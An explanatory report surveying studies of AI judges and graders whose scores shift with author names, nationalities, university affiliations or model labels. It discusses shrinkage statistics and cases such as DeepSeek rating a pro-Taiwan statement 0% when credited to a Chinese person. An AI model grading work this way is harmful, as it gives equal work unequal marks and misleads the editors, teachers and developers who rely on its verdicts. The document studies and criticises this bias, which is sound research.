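# AI judges and graders that weigh reputation over the work itself

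## How a judge can combine reputation with what it reads

An AI judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text) used to score, rank or decide whether to accept a piece of work. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists grader, critic, verifier and examiner among its roles. The output may be a number on a scale, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. A reward model similarly scores answers, after being trained on preferences between them. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. An automated grader is any computed procedure that assigns marks to students, whether a language model or a simple statistical formula.

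In 2026, AI judges do much routine evaluation. Popov (2026) reports in *Same Text, Different Filename* that leading economics journals use Refine.ink, an AI refereeing service, as one step in checking manuscripts before publication. According to Yagubyan (2026) in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, AI developers use judges to rank model outputs, train reward models and fill public leaderboards. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) add in *BIASSCOPE* that judges are also used to build benchmarks and select training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses an AI judge for several of its measures. In education, researchers are testing language models for marking essays and physics answers.

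An AI judge often receives more than the work. It may also see a name, an affiliation, a nationality, the model that produced an answer or a record of past scores. Any such information is a source cue. A human referee can cover the title page, but a language model reads the work and its surrounding context together. Gu and colleagues formally define the two as a single combined input, so a cue anywhere in that input can change the score. Many AI judges do score the same text differently when the cue changes. Deciding whether they are wrong to do so requires both an experiment and a standard for judging the result.

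### Changing the name and nothing else

The experiment keeps the work fixed and changes only the source cue. The resulting change in score is the label effect. Popov takes the design from labour economics, where Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan altered only the names on CVs in 2004. Ye, Wang and colleagues gave an early formal version for AI judges in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They ran the judge, altered one thing that had no bearing on merit, ran it again, and treated a changed verdict as bias. Their alterations included an invented book citation and the name of a well-known model. That rule is not enough on its own, because a judge may change its verdict even when its input stays the same. A good test therefore includes comparisons with a blind condition, where the judge sees the work without any source cue, and with repeated runs on the same input.

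Popov ran both, using four texts of his own that had never appeared online, including a sample exam answer and a survey of junior chess in Wales. He asked three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) to rate the writing from 0 to 10. He submitted each text under six file names, one neutral and five that attributed it to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model rated every text under every name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 calls.

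The study needed this many ratings because the label effects were small compared with the noise. Average effects were mostly 0.1 or 0.2 of a point, whereas 95% of Gemini's single ratings of one text under one name fell within about half a point of their mean. From a pilot in which ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.536, Popov calculated that he needed about 600 ratings per name, or roughly 150 for each of the four texts, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two names. Someone who ran each version only once could easily mistake chance for a preference, or miss a real one.

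A blind condition helps show whether a gap between two names arose because one raised the score or the other lowered it. In Popov's data, files with either kind of personal name tended to score higher than the neutral file, and this difference was larger than the gap between Sergey and Chen. An experiment with only the two names would have missed this larger effect. The blind score is only a baseline, and not necessarily the correct score.

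As a further control, some experiments vary the true source as well as the label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that work credited to the judge itself scored an average of 4.92 or 4.91, depending on its true source, while work credited to another source scored 4.50 or 4.48. Changing the label moved the average score by about 0.4, and changing the true source moved it by at most 0.02.

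A judge's verdicts can vary by chance even when its temperature, which controls how much randomness enters its choice of words, is set to zero, the usual precaution. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used this setting with four judges and ran each comparison ten times on identical input. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Yagubyan left the temperature at its default and gave two small, older OpenAI models closely matched pairs of answers. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict, and it took eleven repeats for a majority vote to match the fifty-run verdict with 95% probability.

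Human reviewing has the same problem. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a conference experiment in which each submission was reviewed both with and without the authors' names. The two procedures agreed on only 40% of the top submissions. The names don't explain all of that disagreement, because reviews that are only moderately reliable would disagree a good deal anyway.

The effect of a label may depend on how the judge receives it, so an effect measured in one setting may not carry over to the system a journal or school runs. When Popov pasted the exam answer and its file name into the prompt, a file name crediting Claude raised Claude Sonnet's average from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the average was lower with the same credit, at 4.49 compared with 4.77.

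### How much weight a name deserves

A label effect shows that the cue moved the score. To say whether it should have, one needs to know what an ideal judge would do with the same information, and statistics has a standard answer. Call the judge's assessment from the work alone the reading. Call what the judge expects before reading, based on the source or its group, the prior. Then

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × group mean,

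where w = prior variance / (prior variance + reading-error variance).

Prior variance is the square of the SD of true quality within the group, and reading-error variance is the square of the SD of the judge's errors. The formula gives the best estimate when true quality follows a bell curve around the group mean, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve around zero and are unrelated to quality. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an individual's score toward their group's average. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) gives Kelley's 1947 version, which weights a candidate's observed score by the reliability of the test.

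Suppose two groups of authors write papers that average 70 and 60, each with an SD of 10, and a judge reads one paper as an 80. If the judge's reading error also has an SD of 10, the weight on its reading is w = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75 if the author is from the first group and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 if the author is from the second. With an error SD of 5, w rises to 100 / 125 = 0.8 and the estimates become 78 and 76. The table adds a worse reader and a better one.

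| SD of reading error | w | Estimate, group averaging 70 | Estimate, group averaging 60 | Average squared error, reading alone | Average squared error, with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 72 | 64 | 400 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 75 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 78 | 76 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 4 | 3.8 |

The gap between the two authors is (1 − w) times the difference between the group means, here 8, 5, 2 and 0.4 points. A judge that reads better should therefore rely less on the name, and it also gains less from using it. Using the name removes half of the average squared error when the SD is 10, but only a fifth when the SD is 5.

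Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers who each err with an SD of 10 reduces the error to an SD of 5, which moves the estimates from 75 and 70 to 78 and 76. Running one AI judge four times does not give the same benefit, because the reruns share that judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve AI essay graders, found that one or two gradings were enough for high self-consistency, but that the scores were off in a direction particular to each judge. As the paper puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The reading error in the formula is the distance from true quality, which can be far larger than the scatter between reruns.

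A model's marking error also depends on what it is given. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions with an average fractional error of about 0.19. The error fell to 0.11 when the model was shown a correct solution and rose to about 0.36 when it was shown a false one. Two human markers differed by about 0.05. The right weight to give an author's reputation would therefore differ across these three conditions, even for the same model.

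### The case for reputation

Defenders of reputation point out that readers can seldom tell how good a work is from the text alone. They can check a proof line by line, but they can't repeat a laboratory experiment from the page, so they have to trust that it went as described and that someone made the small checks no paper has room to list. On this view, who did the work is evidence about whether to believe it, and a judge should not ignore that evidence.

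The gain in accuracy does not depend on knowing the group's mean and spread in advance. Efron and Hastie's textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives an example with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, in which each player's first 90 attempts are used to predict his batting average (hits as a share of attempts) for the rest of the season. Shrinking every early average toward the average of all 18 cut the total squared error by about half, from 0.0425 to 0.0218. James and Stein proved in 1961 that this method lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, as long as the errors are normal and there are at least four quantities to estimate.

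In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna matched submissions at four economics journals to their authors' publication records and to later citations. Among papers that referees had rated equally, those by highly published authors later received more citations. The publication record may have carried information that the referees' ratings lacked. Referees may also hold well-published authors to a higher standard, or famous authors may collect citations because they are famous, in which case citations partly reflect reputation itself.

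Shrinkage also makes the scores calibrated, which means that works scored 75, for example, have an average quality of 75. An editor who sees that score doesn't need to adjust it for the author's group.

Honest use of such evidence can favour familiar authors even when unfamiliar ones are equally good on average. In *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, McCutcheon (2020) models an editor who knows the usual quality of some authors' work but not of others', and who accepts a paper if its expected quality exceeds a high threshold. With every source of variation set to 1 and the threshold at 2, the editor accepts about 4.2% of papers from unfamiliar authors and 5.1% from familiar ones, because better information spreads her estimates more widely and more of them exceed the threshold. Heesen and Romeijn, in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, reach a similar conclusion about research programmes: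 an editor who seeks only quality will still favour the established ones. McCutcheon's remedy is to spend more reviewing effort on unfamiliar authors. If their papers get two reviews and those of familiar authors get one, both acceptance rates come to 4.2%, and the editor does not have to discard anything she knows.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

All of this holds only if the prior is accurate, the judge gives it the weight the formula does, and it is counted only once, even if a later decision-maker also sees the name.

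Suppose both groups average 70, but the judge believes that one of them averages 60. With a reading error of 10, a paper from that group that reads as 80 gets 70, when the correct estimate is 75. The label effect is 5 points, exactly as in the worked example, so nobody can tell from the scores that the judge's belief is wrong this time. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem in economics, where researchers have usually attributed discrimination either to dislike or to accurate beliefs about groups, and fewer than 7% of empirical papers consider inaccurate beliefs. A judge can hold an inaccurate belief without malice. The belief may be true of a whole population but false of the people who submit, because they have already been through some selection. The problem is worse in one respect with an AI judge, because its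 expectations come from its training and nobody can look up the group averages it uses. To tell a true belief from a false one, an auditor needs independent evidence of how good the works are.

A judge that gives reputation too much weight can do worse than a blind one, even when all its beliefs about the groups are correct. If the reading error is 5, w should be 0.8. A judge that uses 0.5 instead gives estimates of 75 and 70 when they should be 78 and 76. Its average squared error is 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 100 = 31.25, compared with 25 if it had ignored the name.

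Under the formula, a justified label effect is also the same for every text if the judge uses one prior for each name and one w. Popov found that the effect varied between texts. Gemini marked the Chen files down by only 0.05 on average relative to the Sergey files, but that average combined a bonus of 0.24 on the exam answer and a penalty of 0.35 on a book extract, among others. In a second study, with 90 AI-written texts, the part of the label effect that stayed constant across texts made up about 63% of label-related variance for the GPT and Gemini judges and about 18% for Claude Sonnet. The simpler reading is that much of the effect has little to do with weighing evidence about authors. The results could still fit the formula if a judge expects different things of the same name in different genres, but that would need its own evidence.

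Reputation can be counted twice without any one person making an error. The judge in the first example reports 75 and 70, having already allowed for the authors' groups. An editor who sees the names mistakes these scores for raw readings and applies the same formula, which gives 72.5 and 65. The gap grows from 5 points to 7.5, and the average squared error from 50 to 62.5. McCutcheon describes a version of this in a footnote, noting that a reviewer who understood the statistics would pull her own score toward the mean before submitting it. An editor who knew she had done so could undo the step and recover the raw score. To do the same with an AI judge, the editor would need to know how much the name had already affected the score, which the score alone does not show. Double counting can also happen when developers train a reward model on verdicts from judges that saw the source, and then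 show the reward model the source as well.

Even without these faults, shrinkage can be unfair to individuals. Efron and Hastie simulated their baseball season a thousand times. Shrinkage gave a much lower total error than the unshrunken averages, but a higher error for the two best and two worst of the 18 players. The best was Roberto Clemente, whose true average was 0.346, and all thousand of his shrunken estimates fell below it. Efron and Hastie remark that he would have had a legitimate complaint if someone had used the estimate to set his salary. The choice of group was partly to blame, since any fan knew that Clemente had led the league for years and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters. They also describe a compromise that limits how far shrinkage may move any one player's estimate, which lowers Clemente's typical error from 0.077 to 0.056 and keeps most of the overall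 gain.

Clemente's complaint is about individual desert, meaning what a person is owed for their own work, whatever others like them have done. In the worked example, with a reading error of 10, papers whose true quality is 80 receive 75 on average if their authors come from the first group and 70 if they come from the second. Equal work gets unequal marks even though the scores are calibrated, the prior is true and the weight is right. There is a short proof that calibration can conflict with equal marks for equal work, and this conflict occurred on a national scale in England's 2020 exam grades.

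## The same statement attributed to people of different nationalities

An author's nationality is very weak evidence of whether a short argument is any good. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how four language models rated 4,800 short statements about politics and health when prompts included the author's nationality. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of its source, for 192,000 ratings in all. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025, and a preprint from that May gives the detailed figures.

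### How the experiment worked

The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral, in versions dating from November 2024 to January 2025. Each model first wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics. The prompt asked for one concise paragraph giving "what you think is the right position to hold" on the topic. The topics formed eight clusters of three and ranged from masks and nutrition policy to renewable energy, labour rights, Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

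The same four models then acted as judges. They rated their agreement with each statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and added a very short explanation. The conditions differed only in a phrase beginning "written by", which the blind condition left out. Four conditions attributed the statement to a human, described either as "a person" or as a person from France, the US or China. One attributed it to an unspecified language model, and the other four each named one of the models in the study and its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". All the human labels were false because models had written every statement.

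Agreeing with a statement is different from judging its quality, as when a teacher thinks an essay excellent but rejects its conclusion. The ratings may not even have measured agreement in a strict sense. On how to organise healthcare, the statements that Germani and Spitale present as representative favour different systems: those from Grok 2 and Mistral favour a single public payer, DeepSeek's favours several regulated insurers, and o3-mini's favours a mix of public funding and private provision. Yet every model gave every other model's statements on this topic an average rating above 85%. A high rating therefore probably meant something closer to calling a position reasonable than to agreeing with it.

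### Ratings without a source

In the blind condition, the average rating was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge, and mostly around 95% or more. Spitale concluded in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* that there is "no LLM war of ideologies". The result partly supports him, but two judges could both average 95% while marking down different statements. The models had also written what they took to be the right position, which tends to produce text that few would object to.

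Taiwan was the main exception. DeepSeek gave its own statements on Taiwan an average of 92%, Mistral's 87% and o3-mini's 83%, but Grok 2's only 56%. The judges therefore had grounds for disagreement on this topic even without labels.

### Where the Chinese label lowered scores

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered all four judges' average ratings. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 points out of 100 across the whole set. The table gives average changes from the blind condition.

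| Statements | Judge | Average change with the Chinese label, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 topics | DeepSeek | −6.2 |
| Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | DeepSeek | −24.4 |
| Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | o3-mini | −2.6 |
| Ukraine | DeepSeek | −23.2 |
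| Gaza | DeepSeek | +1.2 |
| Gaza | Mistral | +0.9 |

Every topic has the same number of statements, so these averages imply a fall of about 51 points for DeepSeek on Taiwan. Taiwan and Ukraine, two of the 24 topics, account for half of its overall fall. The fall averages about 3.4 points across the other 22, but it varies by topic. DeepSeek scored statements much lower under the Chinese label on media freedom and government influence, but showed no significant effect on health misinformation or the regulation of social media. Germani and Spitale saw no visible effect from any judge on the three environmental topics. The announcement in the University of Zurich's *New Publication* states that models rate a statement attributed to a Chinese person lower "regardless of its content", which does not fit these results.

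Mistral's average rating fell more than o3-mini's on the political topics, but only o3-mini's fall was statistically significant. The significance test compared the ranks of ratings, so a few very large falls could lower Mistral's average without affecting the test much. That would be another sign that the effect is concentrated in particular statements.

The American label, like the Chinese one, affected ratings. It lowered them on healthcare, most of all from Grok 2 and on the question of how to structure the healthcare system.

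The most widely repeated numbers come from single statements that Germani and Spitale chose as illustrations. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The same change lowered its rating of a statement supporting Ukraine from 95% to 15% and of one defending press freedom from 95% to 20%. Grok 2 rated a proposal for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". These cases are useful for examining the judges' explanations, but they are far from typical. Each judge rated each statement only once under each description, so the data don't measure how much a single rating would vary if the same test were repeated. Such random variation largely cancels out in averages over hundreds of statements, and it is unlikely to have caused an 85-point fall when the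 judge's explanation refers to the author's nationality.

Labels without a country made little difference. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model lowered the average by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Attributing it to "a person" also changed the averages by less than a point. The large falls on Taiwan and Ukraine therefore came from the word "China", and hardly at all from attributing the statement to someone.

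### What the judges may have been doing

Ratings did not fall by roughly the same amount on every topic, even though scores near the top of the scale had plenty of room to fall. This suggests that the judges were not simply marking down anything Chinese. Popov found a small penalty for a Chinese name in late 2026, when newer models rated the writing of mostly unpolitical texts, which also suggests that the subject matters. A slight general penalty could still account for part of the 3.4 points left over on the other topics.

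Germani and Spitale instead suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and rate a statement lower when it departs from that position. DeepSeek's comments on the Taiwan statement fit this explanation well. With the neutral label, the comments assessed the argument and criticized the statement for overlooking complexities in the One-China policy. With the Chinese label, they rejected the statement on the grounds that a Chinese person should uphold the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's comments on American healthcare followed the same pattern. The Gaza results may fit too, since DeepSeek and Mistral both rated the statements slightly higher with a Chinese label and slightly lower with an American one. The explanation would account for this if the statements were closer to Beijing's position than to Washington's, but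 the study did not measure that.

This expectation is a national stereotype, even if it is true of many people, because it assumes that each person in a country holds the view associated with it. A related problem arises in *silicon sampling*, the use of language models to stand in for survey respondents. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a model that reproduces national averages may still be relying on a stereotype, because people too can agree about a nation's character and be wrong about its population.

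People routinely discount claims that a speaker has a motive to make. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that they find research less credible once they learn that a private funder paid for it. If a judge were doing the same, the result on Taiwan should have been the opposite. Someone with a reason to support Beijing's line should lose credibility when defending it and gain some when contradicting it, since contradicting it may harm them. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, adds that such credit is due only if the person really made the statement and suffered for it. A judge could reasonably doubt that a person from China wrote the Taiwan statement, and here the doubt would have been correct. But that doubt is a reason to distrust the label and doesn't weaken the argument. Loi therefore wants judges to assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the speaker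 is, and how likely it is that the speaker said it.

It is harder to rule out that the label changed how the judge interpreted the text. Grok 2 objected that the healthcare proposal did not match the American system, which would be a fair objection if it had read the proposal as a description of that system. The Taiwan statement leaves less room for such a misreading, because it openly calls for recognition of Taiwan as a sovereign state. The judge might also have taken "Rate your agreement", next to the author's nationality, to ask whether the view suits that author. A single agreement score cannot show whether the label changed how the judge read the text, changed how it read the question, or lowered its opinion of the argument.

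DeepSeek's training is another possible cause. Its recorded reasoning on Taiwan showed a tension between assessing the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's official view. The model gave one pro-independence statement 50% in the blind condition and a very similar one 0% when it was labelled as DeepSeek's own. Germani and Spitale suggest that later stages of training may have rewarded models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. If so, any mention of China might have been enough to trigger the behaviour. This would account for DeepSeek's falls on Taiwan, Ukraine and media freedom, but it is a poor explanation of Grok 2's 14-point fall or its treatment of Americans on healthcare.

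The written explanations can't establish whether the ratings depend on the fit between speaker and position. The prompt listed the rating before the explanation, so some explanations may be justifications for a number the model had already produced. Two further conditions would have helped more. One would describe the author as a person from China who campaigns for Taiwan's independence, which keeps the nationality but removes the expectation that the author supports Beijing. The other would attribute statements supporting Beijing to the same set of people. If the ratings depend on fit, the first condition should restore the rating and the second should produce higher ratings for the Chinese label.

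Loi ran a test of the second kind with political organisations, mostly on newer models. He attributed each of six texts, on opposite sides of three policy questions, to two different sources and collected 2,976 ratings of how strong the argument was. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. It rated an argument about civil rights 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two sources. A fixed preference for one organisation would have produced the same gap on both texts. Because Loi asked about strength rather than agreement, his result also makes it less likely that an ambiguous question alone explains the label effect.

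The fit between source and position does not explain all of Loi's data. One model also treated two German organisations differently although he had placed them on the same side of the debate, and GPT-4o showed no sizeable change in the gap on any pair he tested. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 counted a surprising position against one politician and in favour of another. Its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to a Social Democrat leader, because it seemed inconsistent with her party's views. In another conversation, its rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his change of mind made the case more convincing. The model gave the ratings in each conversation one after another,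 so their order may have affected them.

The argument that reputation is evidence does little to defend the Taiwan result, because DeepSeek seems to have applied an expectation about the author's opinion rather than about the quality of the work. Even an accurate belief about opinion in China would not help a grader judge how well a given paragraph argues for independence.

### What users can do about it

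The study's press release, carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, recommends leaving out the source, running the same question with and without it, using a structured rubric and keeping a human reviewer. It also suggests checking the result with a second model.

The experiment directly supports comparing runs with and without a source, because it was designed around that comparison. Someone checking a single essay would still need several runs of each version. The support for leaving out the source is more limited. Omitting the source necessarily removes the label's effect, and the judges' ratings were closer together without it, but the study had no independent measure of which ratings were correct. It also did not test texts that reveal their author in other ways.

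A second model helps reveal a bias only if it reacts differently from the first. On the three political topics, DeepSeek fell 24 points and o3-mini fell under 3, a gap that would have been a useful warning. Across the full set, however, all four judges moved in the same direction, and two judges with the same bias may well agree.

Germani and Spitale suggest a rubric that scores evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately, with a brief explanation for each, but they did not test one. Their judges gave a single overall score. Loi's results show that asking evaluators to rate the strength of an argument instead of their agreement with it is not enough. In his study, the gap between sources changed little from one text to another for Jev, an evaluator that used its own rubric. The gap was similarly stable for GPT-4o, which did not use that rubric, so the rubric may not be the reason.

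The study also had no human raters, and people can be influenced in the same way. Loi cites a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with politically neutral sayings when these were attributed to a politician from their own party. A human reviewer checking for the effect of a name should therefore read the text before seeing who wrote it.

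## Scientific papers reviewed under famous and obscure affiliations

An author's university is better evidence about a scientific paper than an author's nationality is about a short argument, because good departments hire partly for past research. This makes peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, one of the better cases for letting reputation count. Many journals use single-blind review, where the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. An AI judge that reads papers for such a journal may see the names too. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues note in *Justice in Judgment* (2026) that leading machine-learning conferences already use language models in reviewing or let their reviewers use them.

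### Human reviewers and a Nobel laureate

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much an author's name affects human reviewers. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to a news report, *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. The team emailed about 3,300 researchers to ask them to review the paper for a real journal. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. The share who recommended rejection was 23% with Smith's name, 48% with no name and 65% with Inoua's.

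Compared with the blind condition, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. The experiment used a single paper, and few pairs of co-authors differ so much in fame. Human reviewers do not always respond this strongly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nielsen and colleagues that found only weak evidence of bias based on country or institution when people reviewed abstracts.

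*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) used the same two names in an early test on a language model. It gave the model two abstracts about paying crowdsourced workers, one of which contained everything in the other plus an additional result. It credited the weaker abstract to Smith and the stronger one to Inoua, and the model chose Inoua's because of the extra result. This is only partly reassuring, because a name is most likely to matter when two papers are hard to tell apart, and here the difference was plain.

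### Ten papers under four universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, tested much closer cases by keeping the paper the same and changing only its author. They took ten articles published in early 2025 by PNAS, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and credited each in turn to 40 invented authors. In separate versions, they placed each author at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first acted as the journal's editor, scoring the paper from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject it without review. It also acted as a specialist reviewer, supplied with abstracts of recent papers in the field. In that role it gave a second score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper.

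The team ran every combination 50 times, producing 80,000 responses to each of the five questions. Another 500 blind responses per question brought the total to 402,500. The model had at first correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, so Howell and colleagues altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Naming an author raised the editor's scores by 1.3% and the reviewer's by 1.0%, and lowered the rate of recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, against an overall rate of 6.7%. The size of the drop in rejections is uncertain because the blind rate of 8.2% comes from 500 responses, 41 of them rejections, and so has a margin of error of a point or more. The published standard error is only 0.35 points, but it groups responses by author name and treats all the blind ones as a single name, which largely leaves out the chance variation among them.

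A little-known university reduced this gain. It lowered the editor's scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, or about 0.8 and 0.4 of a point out of 100, given average scores of 82 and 72. Recommendations to reject rose by half a percentage point. On all three measures, papers from the little-known universities still did slightly better than anonymous ones, although 500 blind responses are too few to rule out chance. With human reviewers, Inoua's paper had done clearly worse than the anonymous version.

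The first version of the study, from September 2025, emphasized rejection, reporting "a significantly higher risk of rejection" for low-prestige affiliations despite only modest differences in scores. A revision in August 2026 emphasized the scores instead. Howell and colleagues had run dozens of tests, enough to make some false positives likely, so they applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows. The penalty in the editor's scores remained significant in the physical, biological and social sciences. The overall effect on rejection was barely significant even before correction (p = 0.045), and no single field showed a significant effect on rejection.

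The rejection effect was fragile partly because nearly all of it came from the three biology papers. Affiliation with a little-known university raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.6 points for those papers and by almost nothing for the other seven, which averages to about half a point across all ten. The editor's decisions depended even less on the author. Its rejection rate stayed within a few hundredths of a point of 10% whatever the affiliation, and every rejection was in biology. The simplest explanation is that the model rejected the same biology paper nearly every time, whoever had supposedly written it.

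One finding about rejection was still statistically significant after the correction. Relative to men, women fared worse at the little-known universities than at the famous ones, by 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. The average effects of gender and race on scores were 0.3% or less.

### What a model expects of a Harvard author

Howell and colleagues also looked for the assumptions behind the penalty. They asked GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, to write five CVs for each combination of name, university and field, for a total of 8,000. Their estimates imply that the model gave researchers at the little-known universities about 37% as many publications and 26% as many citations as those at Harvard and Stanford. It was also far less likely to give them tenure, a permanent academic post. In the United States, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions,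 the reverse of the pattern in the CVs.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn exaggerated and partly false associations about universities, but weaker evidence that those associations caused the lower scores. A different model wrote the CVs, and associations that appear in a CV may not affect a review. For instance, 55% of men and 31% of women had tenure in the invented CVs, yet the author's gender barely changed the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to papers.

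### Nine models and 252 conference papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran a larger test, with nine models and 252 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10 under eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including Savannah State in the United States, Rostock in Germany and Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. This allowed 256 comparisons per paper between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked affiliation.

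All nine models favoured the higher-ranked group, but most comparisons were ties. On accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to the stronger institution in 15.3% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 6.2%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite showed the largest gap, at 25.2% to 7.4%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B one of the smallest, at 1.7% to 1.1%. If most of the untied ratings differed by one point, the stronger institution's average advantage was roughly 0.1 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.2 with Gemini.

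Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose names typical of each institution's country, so moving a paper from MIT to Gondar also gave its author an Ethiopian name. Comparisons within one country suggest that the names were not the main cause of the gap between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions. With Gemini, the Technical University of Munich won 26.4% of its comparisons with lower-ranked institutions, while Rostock won 11.5% of its comparisons with higher-ranked ones. The corresponding figures were 25.9% for MIT and 6.2% for Savannah State, and 25.7% for Peking University and 8.0% for Henan.

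The author's publication record often had a larger effect than the affiliation. A separate test attributed the same paper either to an author with 100 publications at top venues or to one with none. Depending on the model and the type of paper, the well-published author received the higher rating in 6% to 52% of comparisons, and the unpublished one in 0% to 11%. GPT-4o mini, among the most sensitive models, rated the well-published author higher in 52.4% of comparisons on accepted papers with a lower-ranked affiliation, and never rated the unpublished author higher. Seniority had a similar effect on some models. Gemini rated the paper higher for a senior researcher than for an undergraduate in 40% to 48% of comparisons and did the reverse in 2% to 6%. Llama 3.1 70B seldom rated them differently.

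Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, asked four models to score abstracts from five sciences on ten criteria, first with the author's name alone and then with an invented CV that was either impressive or weak. In a further test, they credited abstracts to famous researchers. The weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than the strong CVs or famous names raised them. Many abstracts already had top marks and could barely rise, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth.

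That selection is also a problem because extreme scores tend to move back toward the average after almost any change to the prompt, and adding a CV is a large change. The models gave identical scores when they received the same prompt twice, but this does not show how a neutral CV would have affected them. A third condition with such a CV would have separated the effect of a weak record from the effect of extra text.

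The pattern is similar in economics. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested several models on more than 1,000 papers, partly because most economics journals show reviewers the authors' names. Howell and colleagues summarise the result as a preference for elite institutions and prominent male authors.

Small changes in ratings can still alter decisions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% and counted how many decisions changed when they added an affiliation to a paper that previously had none. They report that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, moved 21.4% of rejected papers to acceptance under a higher-ranked affiliation and 17.5% under a lower-ranked one, so prestige accounts for only about 4 points. Across the four models in this analysis, the share of acceptances that became rejections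 was 4 to 7 percentage points higher under a lower-ranked affiliation than under a higher-ranked one. The share of rejections that became acceptances was 2 to 6 points higher under a higher-ranked affiliation. Each group had 126 papers, so these differences amount to three to nine papers per model. The remaining changes came from adding any author at all or from unstable ratings.

Some reviews mentioned the affiliation. Gemini wrote that a paper from the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon a good sign. It wrote that the institution should not affect its review of one paper from Savannah State, then rated the paper a point lower than the version from Tsinghua. It also raised the possibility that a paper from Savannah State was the author's first submission to a top venue, and rated it a point higher than the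 version from MIT.

### Whether soft ratings reveal a hidden bias

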